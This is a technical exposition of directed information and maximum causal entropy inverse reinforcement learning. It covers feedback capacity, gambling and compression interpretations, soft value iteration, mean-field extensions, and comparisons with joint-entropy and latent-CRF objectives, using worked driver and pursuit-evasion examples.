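The starting value matters if, for example, an initial coin toss decides whether a channel will always copy its input perfectly or always output random bits. The directed information can average half a bit per use, but at any positive rate the receiver will fail to decode long messages about half the time, so the capacity is zero. Tatikonda and Mitter prove a more general formula that handles such cases by replacing the average information per use with the largest amount that a long transmission is almost certain to reach. The two quantities agree when the information per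 use settles to a predictable value.

The sender's rule P(x^n||y^{n-1}) is formally a policy, since it gives the probability of each input from the previous inputs and outputs. The channel P(y^n||x^n) stays fixed during the maximisation, as the dynamics of a decision process would. With the channel fixed, H(Y^n) is concave in P(x^n||y^{n-1}) and H(Y^n||X^n) is linear in it. Directed information is therefore concave, so any local maximum is global.

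Maximising directed information and maximising causal entropy can give different policies. Suppose the two-road driver wants to signal to a friend who sees only where the car arrives. If the driver takes the back road with probability b, the directed information per trip is h(b/2) − b bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. This reaches its maximum of 0.322 bits at b = 0.4, while the causal entropy, h(b), is largest at b = 0.5. The best signalling policy uses the back road less often than the maximum-entropy policy because the road's uncertain destination makes it a noisier signal. Each trip is a separate use of a memoryless channel, so feedback about where earlier trips ended would not raise the capacity.

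When a channel has memory, an input can also affect later outputs, so the sender has to plan ahead. Tatikonda and Mitter showed how to turn this planning problem into a Markov decision process. The simplest case is a unifilar channel, in which the current internal condition, the input and the output together determine the next condition. A sender who knows the starting condition can then keep track of it exactly, while the receiver can only assign probabilities to it. The decision process has the following parts:

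- The state is the receiver's probability distribution over the channel's internal condition.
- The action is a complete rule that gives the probability of each input in each possible internal condition.
- The reward is the information that the next output is expected to carry.
- The dynamics update the receiver's distribution after each output.

The feedback capacity is the highest achievable average reward if the sender can eventually move the channel from any internal state to any other. Tsur and colleagues survey ways to compute it, from value iteration, a standard method for solving decision processes, to reinforcement learning for channels with many possible inputs and outputs.

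### Gambling and compression with side information

In gambling, each bit of directed information is worth a doubling of wealth. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, consider a gambler who stakes everything on a series of horse races. Before race i, the gambler receives a tip Yᵢ and then divides the money among the horses. The winner is Xᵢ. To maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, the gambler should bet on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning, given the earlier winners and the tips so far. If there are m horses and each bet pays m times the stake, the expected log of wealth (base 2) grows over n races by

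n log m − H(X^n||Y^n).

Without tips, the last term would be H(X^n). The tips therefore add H(X^n) − H(X^n||Y^n) = I(Y^n→X^n). If the races and tips are independent from one race to the next, this reduces to John Kelly's 1956 result that the value of a tip is its mutual information with the winner.

For example, suppose there are two horses, the last winner wins again three times in four, and each tip is right nine times in ten. A gambler without tips can gain 0.189 bits per race, or growth of about 14 per cent. The tips add 0.412 bits, for a total of 0.601 bits, or growth of about 52 per cent.

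If the gambler knew every tip before the first race, the gain from the tips would be the mutual information, about 0.453 bits per race. The later tips help because they carry information about later winners, which are evidence about earlier ones. A gambler who receives the tips one at a time cannot use the additional 0.04 bits, which are the directed information from winners to later tips. For investments in shares, directed information is only an upper bound on the value of the tips.

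Directed information also determines how quickly an observer can tell whether the inputs influence the outputs. Suppose the outputs either respond to the inputs or come from an unrelated source with the same statistics. If the observer limits the chance of missing a real influence, the lowest possible chance of a false alarm after n steps falls roughly as 2^(−nR), where R is the directed information per step. For the two-road driver, R is 0.311 bits per trip, so the chance of a false alarm halves about every three trips.

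In compression, directed information measures how many bits side information saves. Suppose an encoder must encode each symbol Xᵢ as it arrives, when both the encoder and the decoder have seen Y₁, …, Yᵢ. The average code length is at least H(X^n||Y^n) bits, and the best codes come within one bit per symbol of this limit. Without side information, the limit is H(X^n). The saving is therefore I(Y^n→X^n), give or take one bit per symbol. This margin can be larger than the saving itself, as in the horse-racing example, where the tips would save 0.412 bits per race. The saving is exactly I(Y^n→X^n) if all the conditional probabilities are powers of 1/2.

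The conservation law gives the number of extra bits needed to compress two sequences together when the code leaves out influences between them. Permuter and colleagues show that a code designed as if the inputs had no effect on the outputs is on average I(X^n→Y^n) bits longer than necessary. Leaving out the feedback adds I(Y^{n-1}→X^n) bits, and leaving out both adds the sum of the two, I(X^n;Y^n). For the driver who calls home from N, the best code for a long series of trips needs 1.5 bits per trip. Ignoring the dependence of the place of arrival on the road raises this to 1.811 bits. Ignoring the dependence of the call on the place of arrival instead raises it to 2 bits, and ignoring both raises it to 2.311 bits.

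## The maximum causal entropy problem and its solution

Ziebart and colleagues find the maximum causal entropy policy by varying the policy while the dynamics stay fixed, just as one finds the capacity of a channel with feedback by varying the sender's rule while the channel stays fixed. The solution closely resembles the standard method of computing an optimal policy, and it also supplies a reward function. This section uses natural logarithms, so entropies are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

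### The optimisation problem

The observer has a list of features φ, a set of demonstrations and a model of the dynamics. The problem is to

maximise H(A^T||S^T) over the factors P(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

subject to

E[φ(S^T,A^T)] = Ẽ[φ(S^T,A^T)]

Σ P(aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁) = 1 for every history,

with P(S^T||A^{T-1}) given.

Here E is the expectation when the policy acts in the known dynamics, and Ẽ is the average over the demonstrations. The first constraint is feature matching, and the second makes every factor a probability distribution over the available actions. The features may depend on the whole trajectory, but they are usually sums of the form Σₜ φ(Sₜ,Aₜ).

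The unknown process need not be an agent. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, reverse the usual roles by taking the policy as known and estimating the dynamics. They do this by maximising the entropy of the observations causally conditioned on the actions.

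### Why the problem is convex

A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and every mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Any local maximum is then global. Gleave and Toyer write the problem above in terms of the policy's separate factors and note that it is not convex in general, whereas Ziebart and colleagues call it convex. Both statements are correct because they use different variables.

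Suppose the two-road driver takes the back road with probability b and, on arriving at N, turns left with probability c. The expected number of left turns is bc/2. It equals the demonstrated value, 1/8, if b and c are both 1/2, and also if b = 1 and c = 1/4. Averaging the factors of these two policies gives b = 3/4 and c = 3/8, for which the expected number is 0.141, so the averaged policy does not match the demonstrations.

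The difficulty disappears if we optimize over the whole causally conditioned distribution, which has one number for each pair of action and state sequences. The average of two such distributions describes a driver who tosses a coin before setting out and follows one of the two policies for the entire trip. This driver makes 1/8 of a left turn on average, as required. In general, the probability of a trajectory is P(a^T||s^T) × P(s^T||a^{T-1}), and the second factor is fixed, so expected feature totals are linear in the first. The causal entropy is a weighted sum of terms −p log p, where p is P(a^T||s^T), so it is concave.

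With this choice of variable, the observer must add the constraint that future states cannot affect earlier actions. The separate factors satisfy it automatically, since none of them contains a later state. Without this constraint, we would require only that the probabilities of the two roads sum to 1 for each place of arrival. We could then give the back road probability 1/3 when the car arrives at M and 1 when it arrives at N. Multiplying by the dynamics gives 2/3 for the main road to M, 1/6 for the back road to M and 1/2 for the back road to N. These add up to 4/3, so they do not form a probability distribution. The constraint is linear, so adding it leaves the problem convex. The problem loses this convexity if the entropy conditions on future states, as *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) points out.

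The problem is convex but can still be large. With two states, two actions and ten steps, the whole distribution has over a million entries. Chen and Ziebart therefore recommend solving the dual problem, which has one unknown for each feature.

### Deriving the solution

The standard way to handle the feature constraints is to attach a multiplier to each and add them to the objective. This gives the Lagrangian

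H(A^T||S^T) + w·(E[φ] − Ẽ[φ]).

For fixed multipliers w, the term w·Ẽ[φ] is a constant. Suppose also that the features add up over steps and that the dynamics are Markov. The policy then has to maximise

E[Σₜ w·φ(Sₜ,Aₜ) − log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)].

The first part is the expected total of a reward w·φ(s,a), so the multipliers are reward weights. The second part is the causal entropy. The rule for choosing among policies therefore selects the policy of an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising.

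We can find this agent's policy by starting at the last step. In state s, the agent maximises

Σₐ π(a|s) [w·φ(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

over probabilities that sum to 1. If μ is the multiplier for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

w·φ(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 + μ = 0.

Therefore log π(a|s) is w·φ(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

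π(a|s) = exp(w·φ(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ exp(w·φ(s,a)).

Substituting this into the objective makes every bracket equal to log Z(s), which is therefore the largest value the agent can obtain from state s. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy obtains as much.

One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward and also leads to a new state s′, from which the agent can obtain log Z(s′). The agent does not choose s′, so this value enters as an average over the dynamics. The rest of the calculation is the same, with the immediate reward plus the average future value in place of w·φ(s,a). Repeating it back to the first step gives the theorem of Ziebart and colleagues:

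log Z(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) log Z(s′)

log Z(s) = log Σₐ Z(s,a)

π(a|s) = Z(s,a) / Z(s).

The sum in the first line runs over next states s′ and is absent at the last step. All three quantities also depend on how many steps remain.

The second line is a "log-sum-exp", a softened maximum. If two actions have values 0 and 5, it gives 5.007, slightly more than the larger value. If both have value 0, it gives log 2, or 0.693, the entropy of choosing between two equally likely actions. Replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, so Gleave and Toyer call the recursion soft value iteration. They write Q(s,a) for log Z(s,a) and V(s) for log Z(s).

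The resulting policy depends only on the current state, although the original problem allowed it to use the entire history, so it can describe the demonstrator poorly. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagines ships from the east and the west that pass through the same narrow channel on the way to a port. Afterwards the eastern ships always go north-east around an island, and the western ships always go north-west. If the features describe only position and heading, and the two routes are otherwise alike, the solution gives every ship an even chance of going either way. The observer can correct this by including each ship's origin in the state or by using features of the whole route. With whole-route features, the recursion runs over histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart's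 doctoral thesis (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, covers this case.

### Computing the policy and the weights

To find the weights for which the model's feature totals equal those in the demonstrations, the algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats three steps.

The backward pass computes log Z(s,a), log Z(s) and the policy at step T, then at step T − 1, and so on to the beginning. The forward pass computes the probability Dₜ(s,a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t:

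D₁(s,a) = P(s) π₁(a|s)

Dₜ(s,a) = [Σ Dₜ₋₁(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)] πₜ(a|s),

where the sum runs over the previous state s′ and action a′. Multiplying each Dₜ(s,a) by φ(s,a) and adding over states, actions and steps gives the model's expected totals. The third step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient,

Ẽ[φ] − E[φ].

If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if they contain less, it goes down.

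These updates minimise the dual function, which is the largest value of the Lagrangian for given weights:

g(w) = E[log Z(S₁)] − w·Ẽ[φ].

The Lagrangian is linear in w for each policy, so its maximum over policies is convex in w. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes therefore cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Gleave and Toyer show that the updates also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, and when framed as likelihood maximisation, the method can use rewards that are not linear in the features. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest worst-case log loss of any forecast that uses only what has been revealed so far.

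Most of the computation goes into solving a new planning problem after every change to the weights. Heim's ships move in four directions on a grid of 100 by 100 positions, so each pass must cover 40,000 state-action pairs at every step of the voyage. This still takes far less computation than adding up the exponentially many possible voyages one by one.

Heim also writes that the learned policy should give equal probability to every action in a state that the demonstrations never visit, but the solution does not have this property in general. The weights apply to features wherever they occur, so a ship in an unvisited part of the sea would still tend to head for a port that the demonstrations had shown to be valuable. This is how a reward function generalises to new situations, though the generalisation can be wrong.

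### What a driver's choices imply

In the two-road example, let the reward be 0 for arriving at M and v for arriving at N, with no cost for either road. Then log Z is 0 for the main road and v/2 for the back road, which reaches N half the time. The driver takes the back road with probability

exp(v/2) / (1 + exp(v/2)).

Suppose an observer sees the driver on the back road 70 per cent of the time. The odds are 0.7/0.3, so v/2 = log(7/3) = 0.847 and v = 1.69. The choices imply that N is worth 1.69 more than M.

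The algorithm finds the same answer step by step. The demonstrated total is 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 arrivals at N per trip. If v starts at 0, the model predicts 0.25, so the gradient is 0.1. With steps of ten times the gradient, v rises to 1.00, then 1.39, 1.55 and 1.63, and continues towards 1.69. The dual function's minimum is 0.611 nats, which is also the causal entropy of a driver who takes the back road 70 per cent of the time.

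The value of 1.69 is relative to the randomness in the driver's choices. If v were twice as large, the driver would take the back road 84 per cent of the time instead of 70. An observer cannot tell whether a driver cares more about the destination or just chooses less randomly.

The value of N may also include the value of having choices there. Suppose both rewards are zero, and the driver can choose between two equally good deliveries at N but has no choice at M. Now log Z is log 2 at N and 0 at M, so log Z for the back road is ½ log 2 = 0.347. The driver therefore takes the back road with probability √2/(1 + √2) = 0.586. A driver who took each road half the time and chose evenly between the deliveries would have a causal entropy of 1.25 bits. Taking the back road with probability 0.586 instead raises this to 1.27 bits, the maximum for any policy.

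An action gains value from later decisions but not from later chance events. If a dispatcher assigned the delivery by tossing a coin, log Z at N would be 0 and the driver would take each road half the time. Uncertainty about where the back road leads doesn't affect the choice either.

The inferred rewards change accordingly. If the driver takes the back road 70 per cent of the time and can choose between two deliveries at N, the reward v for arriving at N must satisfy (v + log 2)/2 = 0.847. This gives v = 1.00 instead of 1.69, because the choice of delivery accounts for the remaining 0.69.

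Later choices should count in this way only if they are real alternatives. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good routes, two of which share a road and separate only near the end. The standard solution gives each route a probability of 1/3, so two thirds of drivers take the shared road. If the final stretches are so short that nobody would regard them as different routes, we would expect about half the drivers to take the shared road and a quarter to take each branch. Economists have long criticised choice models in which the relative probability of two options depends only on their own rewards.

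Mai and colleagues multiply the entropy of the choice in each state by a weight, which they fit along with the rewards. If the weight at the fork is μ, the choice there adds μ log 2 to the value of the shared road instead of log 2. As μ approaches zero, the probabilities approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On taxi routes and in a grid world, their model recovered rewards and routes better than the standard one. Their model has more parameters, and someone has to decide which features of a junction indicate that its branches are nearly the same.

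### Achievable features and full support

Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy match the demonstrated feature totals (the features are achievable) while giving every action a positive probability (the distribution has full support). These conditions guarantee that the dual reaches its minimum at finite weights and that this minimum equals the maximum of the original problem.

Small samples can easily violate the first condition. Suppose an observer records ten trips, seven of them on the back road, and six of those seven end at N. The average is 0.6 arrivals at N per trip, but even a driver who always took the back road would average only 0.5, so no policy matches the data. Yet six or more arrivals in seven trips would happen by luck one time in 16. The observer can avoid the problem by computing the demonstrated total from the known dynamics instead of counting arrivals. Seven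 trips in ten on the back road then count as 0.35 arrivals per trip, however many actually ended at N. Achievability can also fail if the demonstrator knew something that the model leaves out, such as where the back road would lead that day.

A driver who takes the back road on every trip satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model's probability of taking the back road approaches 1 only as v grows without limit, so no finite reward matches the demonstrations. The same difficulty arises whenever the features reveal that a demonstrator never takes some available action.

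The usual remedy is to let the model's totals differ from the demonstrated ones by up to a margin ε. Chen and Ziebart explain that this adds a penalty on large weights to the dual problem, known as L1 or L2 regularisation depending on how one measures the difference. With a margin of 0.05, the model needs only 0.45 arrivals at N per trip for the driver who always takes the back road. The fitted probability of taking the back road is then 0.9, and v is 2 log 9 = 4.39. A margin of 0.15 gives the same result for the observer with 0.6 arrivals per trip.

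Chen and Ziebart would set the margin according to the size of the sample. If the constraints are too tight, the model fits chance patterns in the data, and if they are too loose, it predicts poorly. In the example, the inferred value of N depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 0.01 for the driver who always takes the back road would raise v from 4.39 to 7.78.

### Learning to hover

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on controlling a simulated helicopter. The states and actions are continuous, the dynamics are linear with random disturbances, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. The features are the products of pairs of state and action variables. Log Z is then also quadratic, so the backward pass only updates a matrix, and the resulting policy adds Gaussian noise to the optimal action.

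They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering, producing five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then inferred one cost function with maximum causal entropy and another with maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for costs under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. For each inferred cost, they computed the optimal controller and measured its performance under the true cost.

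The controller from maximum margin planning performed badly because no trajectory with the demonstrated features was optimal under any cost function. The controller from maximum causal entropy performed better than the demonstrations.

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the optimal controller for the inferred cost does at least as well in expectation as the demonstrator. The maximum causal entropy policy matches the demonstrated features, so its expected true cost equals the demonstrator's. The noise in its actions can only add to that cost, and removing the noise leaves the optimal controller for the inferred cost.

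This result goes beyond imitation, but the experiment satisfied the method's assumptions unusually well. The true cost was quadratic, the model of the dynamics was correct, and the demonstrator's mistakes were random. A pilot's consistent bad habit would have affected the inferred cost.

### Processes without a last step

A backward pass has to start somewhere, and an endless process has no last step. The causally conditioned probability also tends towards zero as the number of factors grows. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid both problems by maximising the discounted causal entropy subject to matching discounted feature totals. They call the solutions soft Bellman policies. The recursion loses its dependence on time and becomes a pair of equations,

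Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

One can solve them by starting with any guess for V and applying the two equations repeatedly. If the guess is wrong by at most δ in every state, the new Q is wrong by at most γδ. The log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs, so the new V is also wrong by at most γδ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than one per cent of its original size. The same argument shows that the equations have only one solution.

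Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reformulated the problem in terms of occupation measures. An occupation measure ν(s,a) is the share of time, suitably discounted, that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Feature totals are linear in ν, and so is the requirement that the agent enter each state as often as the dynamics imply. The causal entropy is proportional to

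−Σ ν(s,a) log[ν(s,a)/ν(s)],

which is concave. The problem is therefore convex with only one variable for each combination of state and action, instead of one for each pair of sequences.

Discounting is unsuitable if the distant future matters as much as the present. The alternative is to maximise the average causal entropy per step while matching the average features per step. Wu and colleagues developed this version for a single agent in 2023. The soft Bellman equations then contain an additional unknown ρ, the average reward plus entropy per step:

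ρ + V(s) = log Σₐ exp[w·φ(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

Adding a constant to V in every state leaves this equation true, so V is no longer unique. Errors also need not shrink, because there is no discount factor. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, restore the shrinkage by subtracting a part that all the transition probabilities share. For example, if every action in every state leads to a particular state s₀ with probability at least 0.1, we can subtract 0.1 from each of these probabilities and solve the equations with the remainder, without ρ. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.9, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The solution V also solves the original equation, with ρ = 0.1 × V(s₀).

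### Many agents and mean-field games

When there are several agents, the dynamics each one faces depend on what the others do. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising the causal entropy of all their actions jointly is not a convex problem unless the agents share the same rewards, because the feature constraints contain products of different agents' policies. They instead update one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, which may not find the best solution.

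A mean-field game simplifies the problem by assuming a population so large that no individual affects it. Each agent responds only to the distribution of the population over states. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given this distribution, and the policies together produce that distribution. Suppose the back road leads to N less often when more drivers use it. An observer who knows how many use it can treat the resulting probability as fixed, so the problem again involves a single driver and known dynamics.

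Alkır and colleagues use this simplification to extend the average-reward version to mean-field games. They maximise the average causal entropy subject to feature matching and to the condition that the policy preserve the observed distribution. If μ is the observed distribution, the occupation measure is simply μ(s)π(a|s). The problem is convex, and its dual has the same optimal value. For given multipliers, the policy is

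π(a|s) ∝ exp[w·φ(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′)],

where there is one multiplier β(s′) for each state. These multipliers play a similar part to log Z of the next state in the original recursion. They are unknowns in the dual like the reward weights, so each gradient step requires only a sum over states and actions and no planning.

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024), an earlier paper on the discounted version, gives the speed of convergence. With a small enough constant step, the dual function's distance from its minimum after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. If the multipliers are uniquely determined, their error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. In the two-road example, they would not be uniquely determined if the model had one weight for arriving at N and another for taking the back road, because changes to the two weights can cancel, but the policy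 would still be unique.

Both mean-field versions start from a list of features. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) replaces the list with a kernel, a measure of how similar two situations are, which allows a much wider range of reward functions. Alkır and colleagues do the same for average rewards. The dual no longer has a simple formula, so they maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations and solve the soft Bellman equations at each step. They tested the feature-list version on a model of spreading malware and the kernel version on a model of consumer choice. In both tests, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'.

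Alkır and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are in an exact equilibrium, so each maximises reward with no bonus for randomising. When the reward is linear in the features, a policy that matches their feature totals must be optimal too. But finite multipliers give every action a positive probability, so the resulting policy can be optimal only if all actions are equally good in every state. The dual therefore has no finite minimum point for most equilibria, just as no finite reward matches the driver who always takes the back road. The guarantee that the multipliers converge requires such a point, so it applies to demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions, or to a version of the problem that allows a margin in matching the features.

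## Why the entropy leaves out future states

An observer could also follow Jaynes's principle by maximising the entropy of the whole trip, or the entropy of the choice of road once the place of arrival is known. When chance affects what happens next, these alternatives can lead to different policies and imply different rewards. To compare them, suppose first that there are no rewards and no demonstrations to match, so the policy depends only on the objective.

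### Three objectives for one driver

Let b be the probability that the two-road driver takes the back road, and let h(b) be the entropy, in bits, of a choice with probabilities b and 1 − b. The three candidates are

joint entropy = h(b) + b

conditional entropy = h(b) + b − h(b/2)

causal entropy = h(b).

The joint entropy includes the term b because the driver takes the back road with probability b, and taking it adds one bit of uncertainty about the destination. The conditional entropy is the joint entropy minus the entropy of the destination, which is N with probability b/2.

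The slope of h(b) is log[(1 − b)/b]. Causal entropy is therefore largest when (1 − b)/b = 1, which gives b = 1/2.

For joint entropy, the slope is log[(1 − b)/b] + 1. It is zero when (1 − b)/b = 1/2, which gives b = 2/3. Each of the three possible trips then has probability 1/3, and no distribution over three outcomes has more entropy.

For conditional entropy, the slope is zero when

log[2(1 − b)/b] = ½ log[(2 − b)/b].

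Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives 4(1 − b)² = b(2 − b), or 5b² − 10b + 4 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is b = 1 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.553.

The table compares the three policies. The last column is the log loss of an observer who forecasts with that policy, if the driver always takes the road with the lower forecast probability.

| Probability of back road | Joint entropy (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Causal entropy (bits) | Worst-case log loss (bits) |
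|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.689 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.553 | 1.545 | 0.694 | 0.992 | 1.161 |
| 0.667 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 1.585 |

Joint entropy favours the back road because its destination is unpredictable. If the road led to ten equally likely places instead of two, the probability of taking it would rise to 10/11. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the extra term a "bonus entropy" and warn that it can produce policies that simply head for the most random parts of the environment.

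The bonus also depends on how much detail the observer records. Suppose an attendant at N assigns each car at random to one of four parking spaces. If the observer records the space, the back road's outcome has 2 bits of entropy instead of 1, and the selected probability rises from 2/3 to 4/5. The causal entropy policy remains at 1/2.

Maximising the conditional entropy favours choices that can't be inferred from the place of arrival. Arrival at N reveals the road, so the only uncertainty is about cars at M. The road taken by a car at M is most uncertain when b is 2/3, because the car is then equally likely to have come by either road. But as b rises, more cars arrive at N, where there is no uncertainty. Taking both effects into account, the conditional entropy is greatest when b is 0.553.

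In some environments, maximizing conditional entropy cannot select a policy. Suppose the two roads differ in length and the record of each arrival includes the car's mileage. The mileage shows which road the car took, so the conditional entropy is zero for every b. The same is true whenever each state reveals the action that led to it, as in a maze where every move succeeds and leads to a different square.

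Feature matching does not help in such cases. When the record includes mileage, the three policies that matched the same Monday and Tuesday averages all have zero conditional entropy, although their causal entropies differ.

Causal entropy is also better for forecasting. Ziebart and colleagues point out that their guarantee on worst-case log loss does not hold for policies that maximise joint or conditional entropy. The forecaster has to predict each action before seeing what follows it, so the relevant loss is −log P(A^T||S^T). In the table, only the forecast of 1/2 limits the loss to 1 bit whatever the driver does.

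### The latent CRF

The main alternative that Ziebart and colleagues considered starts from the conditional random field (CRF), a widely used model for labelling sequences. A CRF takes the entire state sequence as known and gives each action sequence a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(S^T,A^T)). Maximising conditional entropy with the states as fixed data produces this form.

A CRF cannot be applied directly to the driver. If the only reward is v for arriving at N, then every road that could have led to the known place of arrival has the same reward. That reward cancels from the probabilities, so the choice of road provides no evidence about v. The observer also cannot use the place of arrival to forecast an earlier choice.

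The latent CRF deals with this by averaging over the future states. For each action, it adds up exp(total reward) over everything that could follow, weighted by the probabilities of the states. In the two-road example this gives, in the natural units used for rewards,

Z(main road) = 1

Z(back road) = ½ + ½ eᵛ.

If the driver takes the back road 70 per cent of the time, the ratio of the two routes' total weights must be 7/3, so eᵛ = 11/3 and v = 1.30. Maximum causal entropy gives v = 1.69 from the same trips.

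The difference comes from the order of two operations. Maximum causal entropy averages the values of the possible next states, while the latent CRF averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm:

log Z(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + log Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′).

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the latent CRF assigns a gamble a value at least as high as its mean. It therefore fits the driver's frequent choice of the back road with a smaller advantage of N over M.

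Each term in the sum equals exp[log Z(s′) + log P(s′|s,a)]. The formula is then a softened maximum over next states, just like the one over actions, as if the agent chose the next state and incurred a penalty of −log P(s′|s,a). The penalty for reaching N from the back road would be log 2, or 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues call this interpretation "disconcerting", because the agent accepts a penalty to ignore the true randomness of the dynamics. With v = 1.30, the modelled driver would reach N on 79 per cent of back-road trips, although the real road leads there only half the time. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same effect, in which next states "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

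Both values of v fit the observed trips exactly, so these trips cannot show which model is right. The models could be tested if roadworks sent all back-road traffic to N. Maximum causal entropy predicts that the driver would then take the back road 84 per cent of the time, while the latent CRF predicts 79 per cent.

If the observer keeps the dynamics fixed and infers the reward of an agent who maximises reward plus joint entropy, v is only 0.31, because most of the back road's appeal comes from its unpredictability. If the agent maximises reward plus conditional entropy instead, v is 0.93.

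### Good luck and bad luck

The latent CRF is especially limited when outcomes are bad. As v falls, Z(back road) approaches 1/2 from above, so the probability of taking the back road stays above 1/3 however bad N is. If a driver takes the back road only one time in ten, no value of v fits, and the observer would have to add a separate penalty for the road itself. Maximum causal entropy fits this driver with v = −4.39.

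*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that, in general, one very good outcome can dominate the softened maximum even when other outcomes are likely and extremely bad, so an agent who follows these values may take extreme risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics.

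Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100, so its average reward is −49.5. If each reward counts once and isn't discounted, the latent CRF's formula still gives the shortcut a value of 1 − log 2 = 0.31 and a one-in-three chance that the agent takes it. Since the safe path takes an extra step, strong enough discounting would make the shortcut the more likely choice under this formula. Under maximum causal entropy, the agent would almost never take the shortcut.

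### The formula for whole trajectories

The same error can arise from a formula for the probability of a trajectory. In Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model, this probability is proportional to exp(total reward), multiplied by the transition probabilities if the dynamics are random.

Leaving out the transition probabilities would make the problem worse. Suppose arriving at N earns a reward of log 2. The exponentiated rewards of the three possible trips are then 1 for the main road to M, 1 for the back road to M and 2 for the back road to N. After normalising, the back road would lead to N two times in three, which no driver can bring about. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states more generally that maximising entropy over whole paths may not give a distribution equal to a policy multiplied by the dynamics.

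Including the transition probabilities does not fully correct this, because the formula still divides by the same constant for every trajectory. With v = 1.69, it gives a 64 per cent chance of reaching N, but even a driver who always took the back road would get there only half the time. Osa and colleagues show that the formula in effect adds the log-probabilities of the transitions to the reward, which they consider one of the main theoretical drawbacks of the 2008 approach.

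*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still uses this formula for the trajectories of a demonstrator who is assumed to maximise reward plus the entropy of the policy. The two descriptions agree if the dynamics are deterministic, but in general they do not. For example, when v = 1.69, the assumed demonstrator would take the back road 70 per cent of the time and reach N on 35 per cent of trips, whereas the formula gives 64 per cent for N.

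An observer can use the formula without a model of the dynamics, which is part of its appeal. Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, estimates the normalising constant from sampled trajectories. It weights each sample by its unnormalised probability under the formula, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the method is practical for robots with complicated dynamics. However, its theoretical justification requires those dynamics to be deterministic.

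The trajectory formula can still lead to causal entropy. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* approximates the formula's distribution p with the closest distribution q that keeps the true dynamics, so that only the policy can vary. The closest q minimises the expected value of log[q(trajectory)/p(trajectory)]. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel from the ratio. Minimising what remains is equivalent to maximising reward plus causal entropy, so the result is the maximum causal entropy policy.

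### Pursuit and evasion on a grid

Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum causal entropy with the latent CRF in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents took turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each had a mobility between 0.2 and 1, the probability that an attempted move would succeed, and a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the other agents. Being caught did not end the game. Some of the behaviour was surprisingly complex, such as when an evader might help its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave the evader alone.

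They drew the mobilities and utilities at random and computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons. At each decision, an agent took an action that was optimal for a randomly chosen horizon, which made its behaviour varied but purposeful. For each of six settings, they generated six trajectories of 40 steps, using five to train the models and one to test them. The models were given the mobilities but had to infer the utilities from behaviour.

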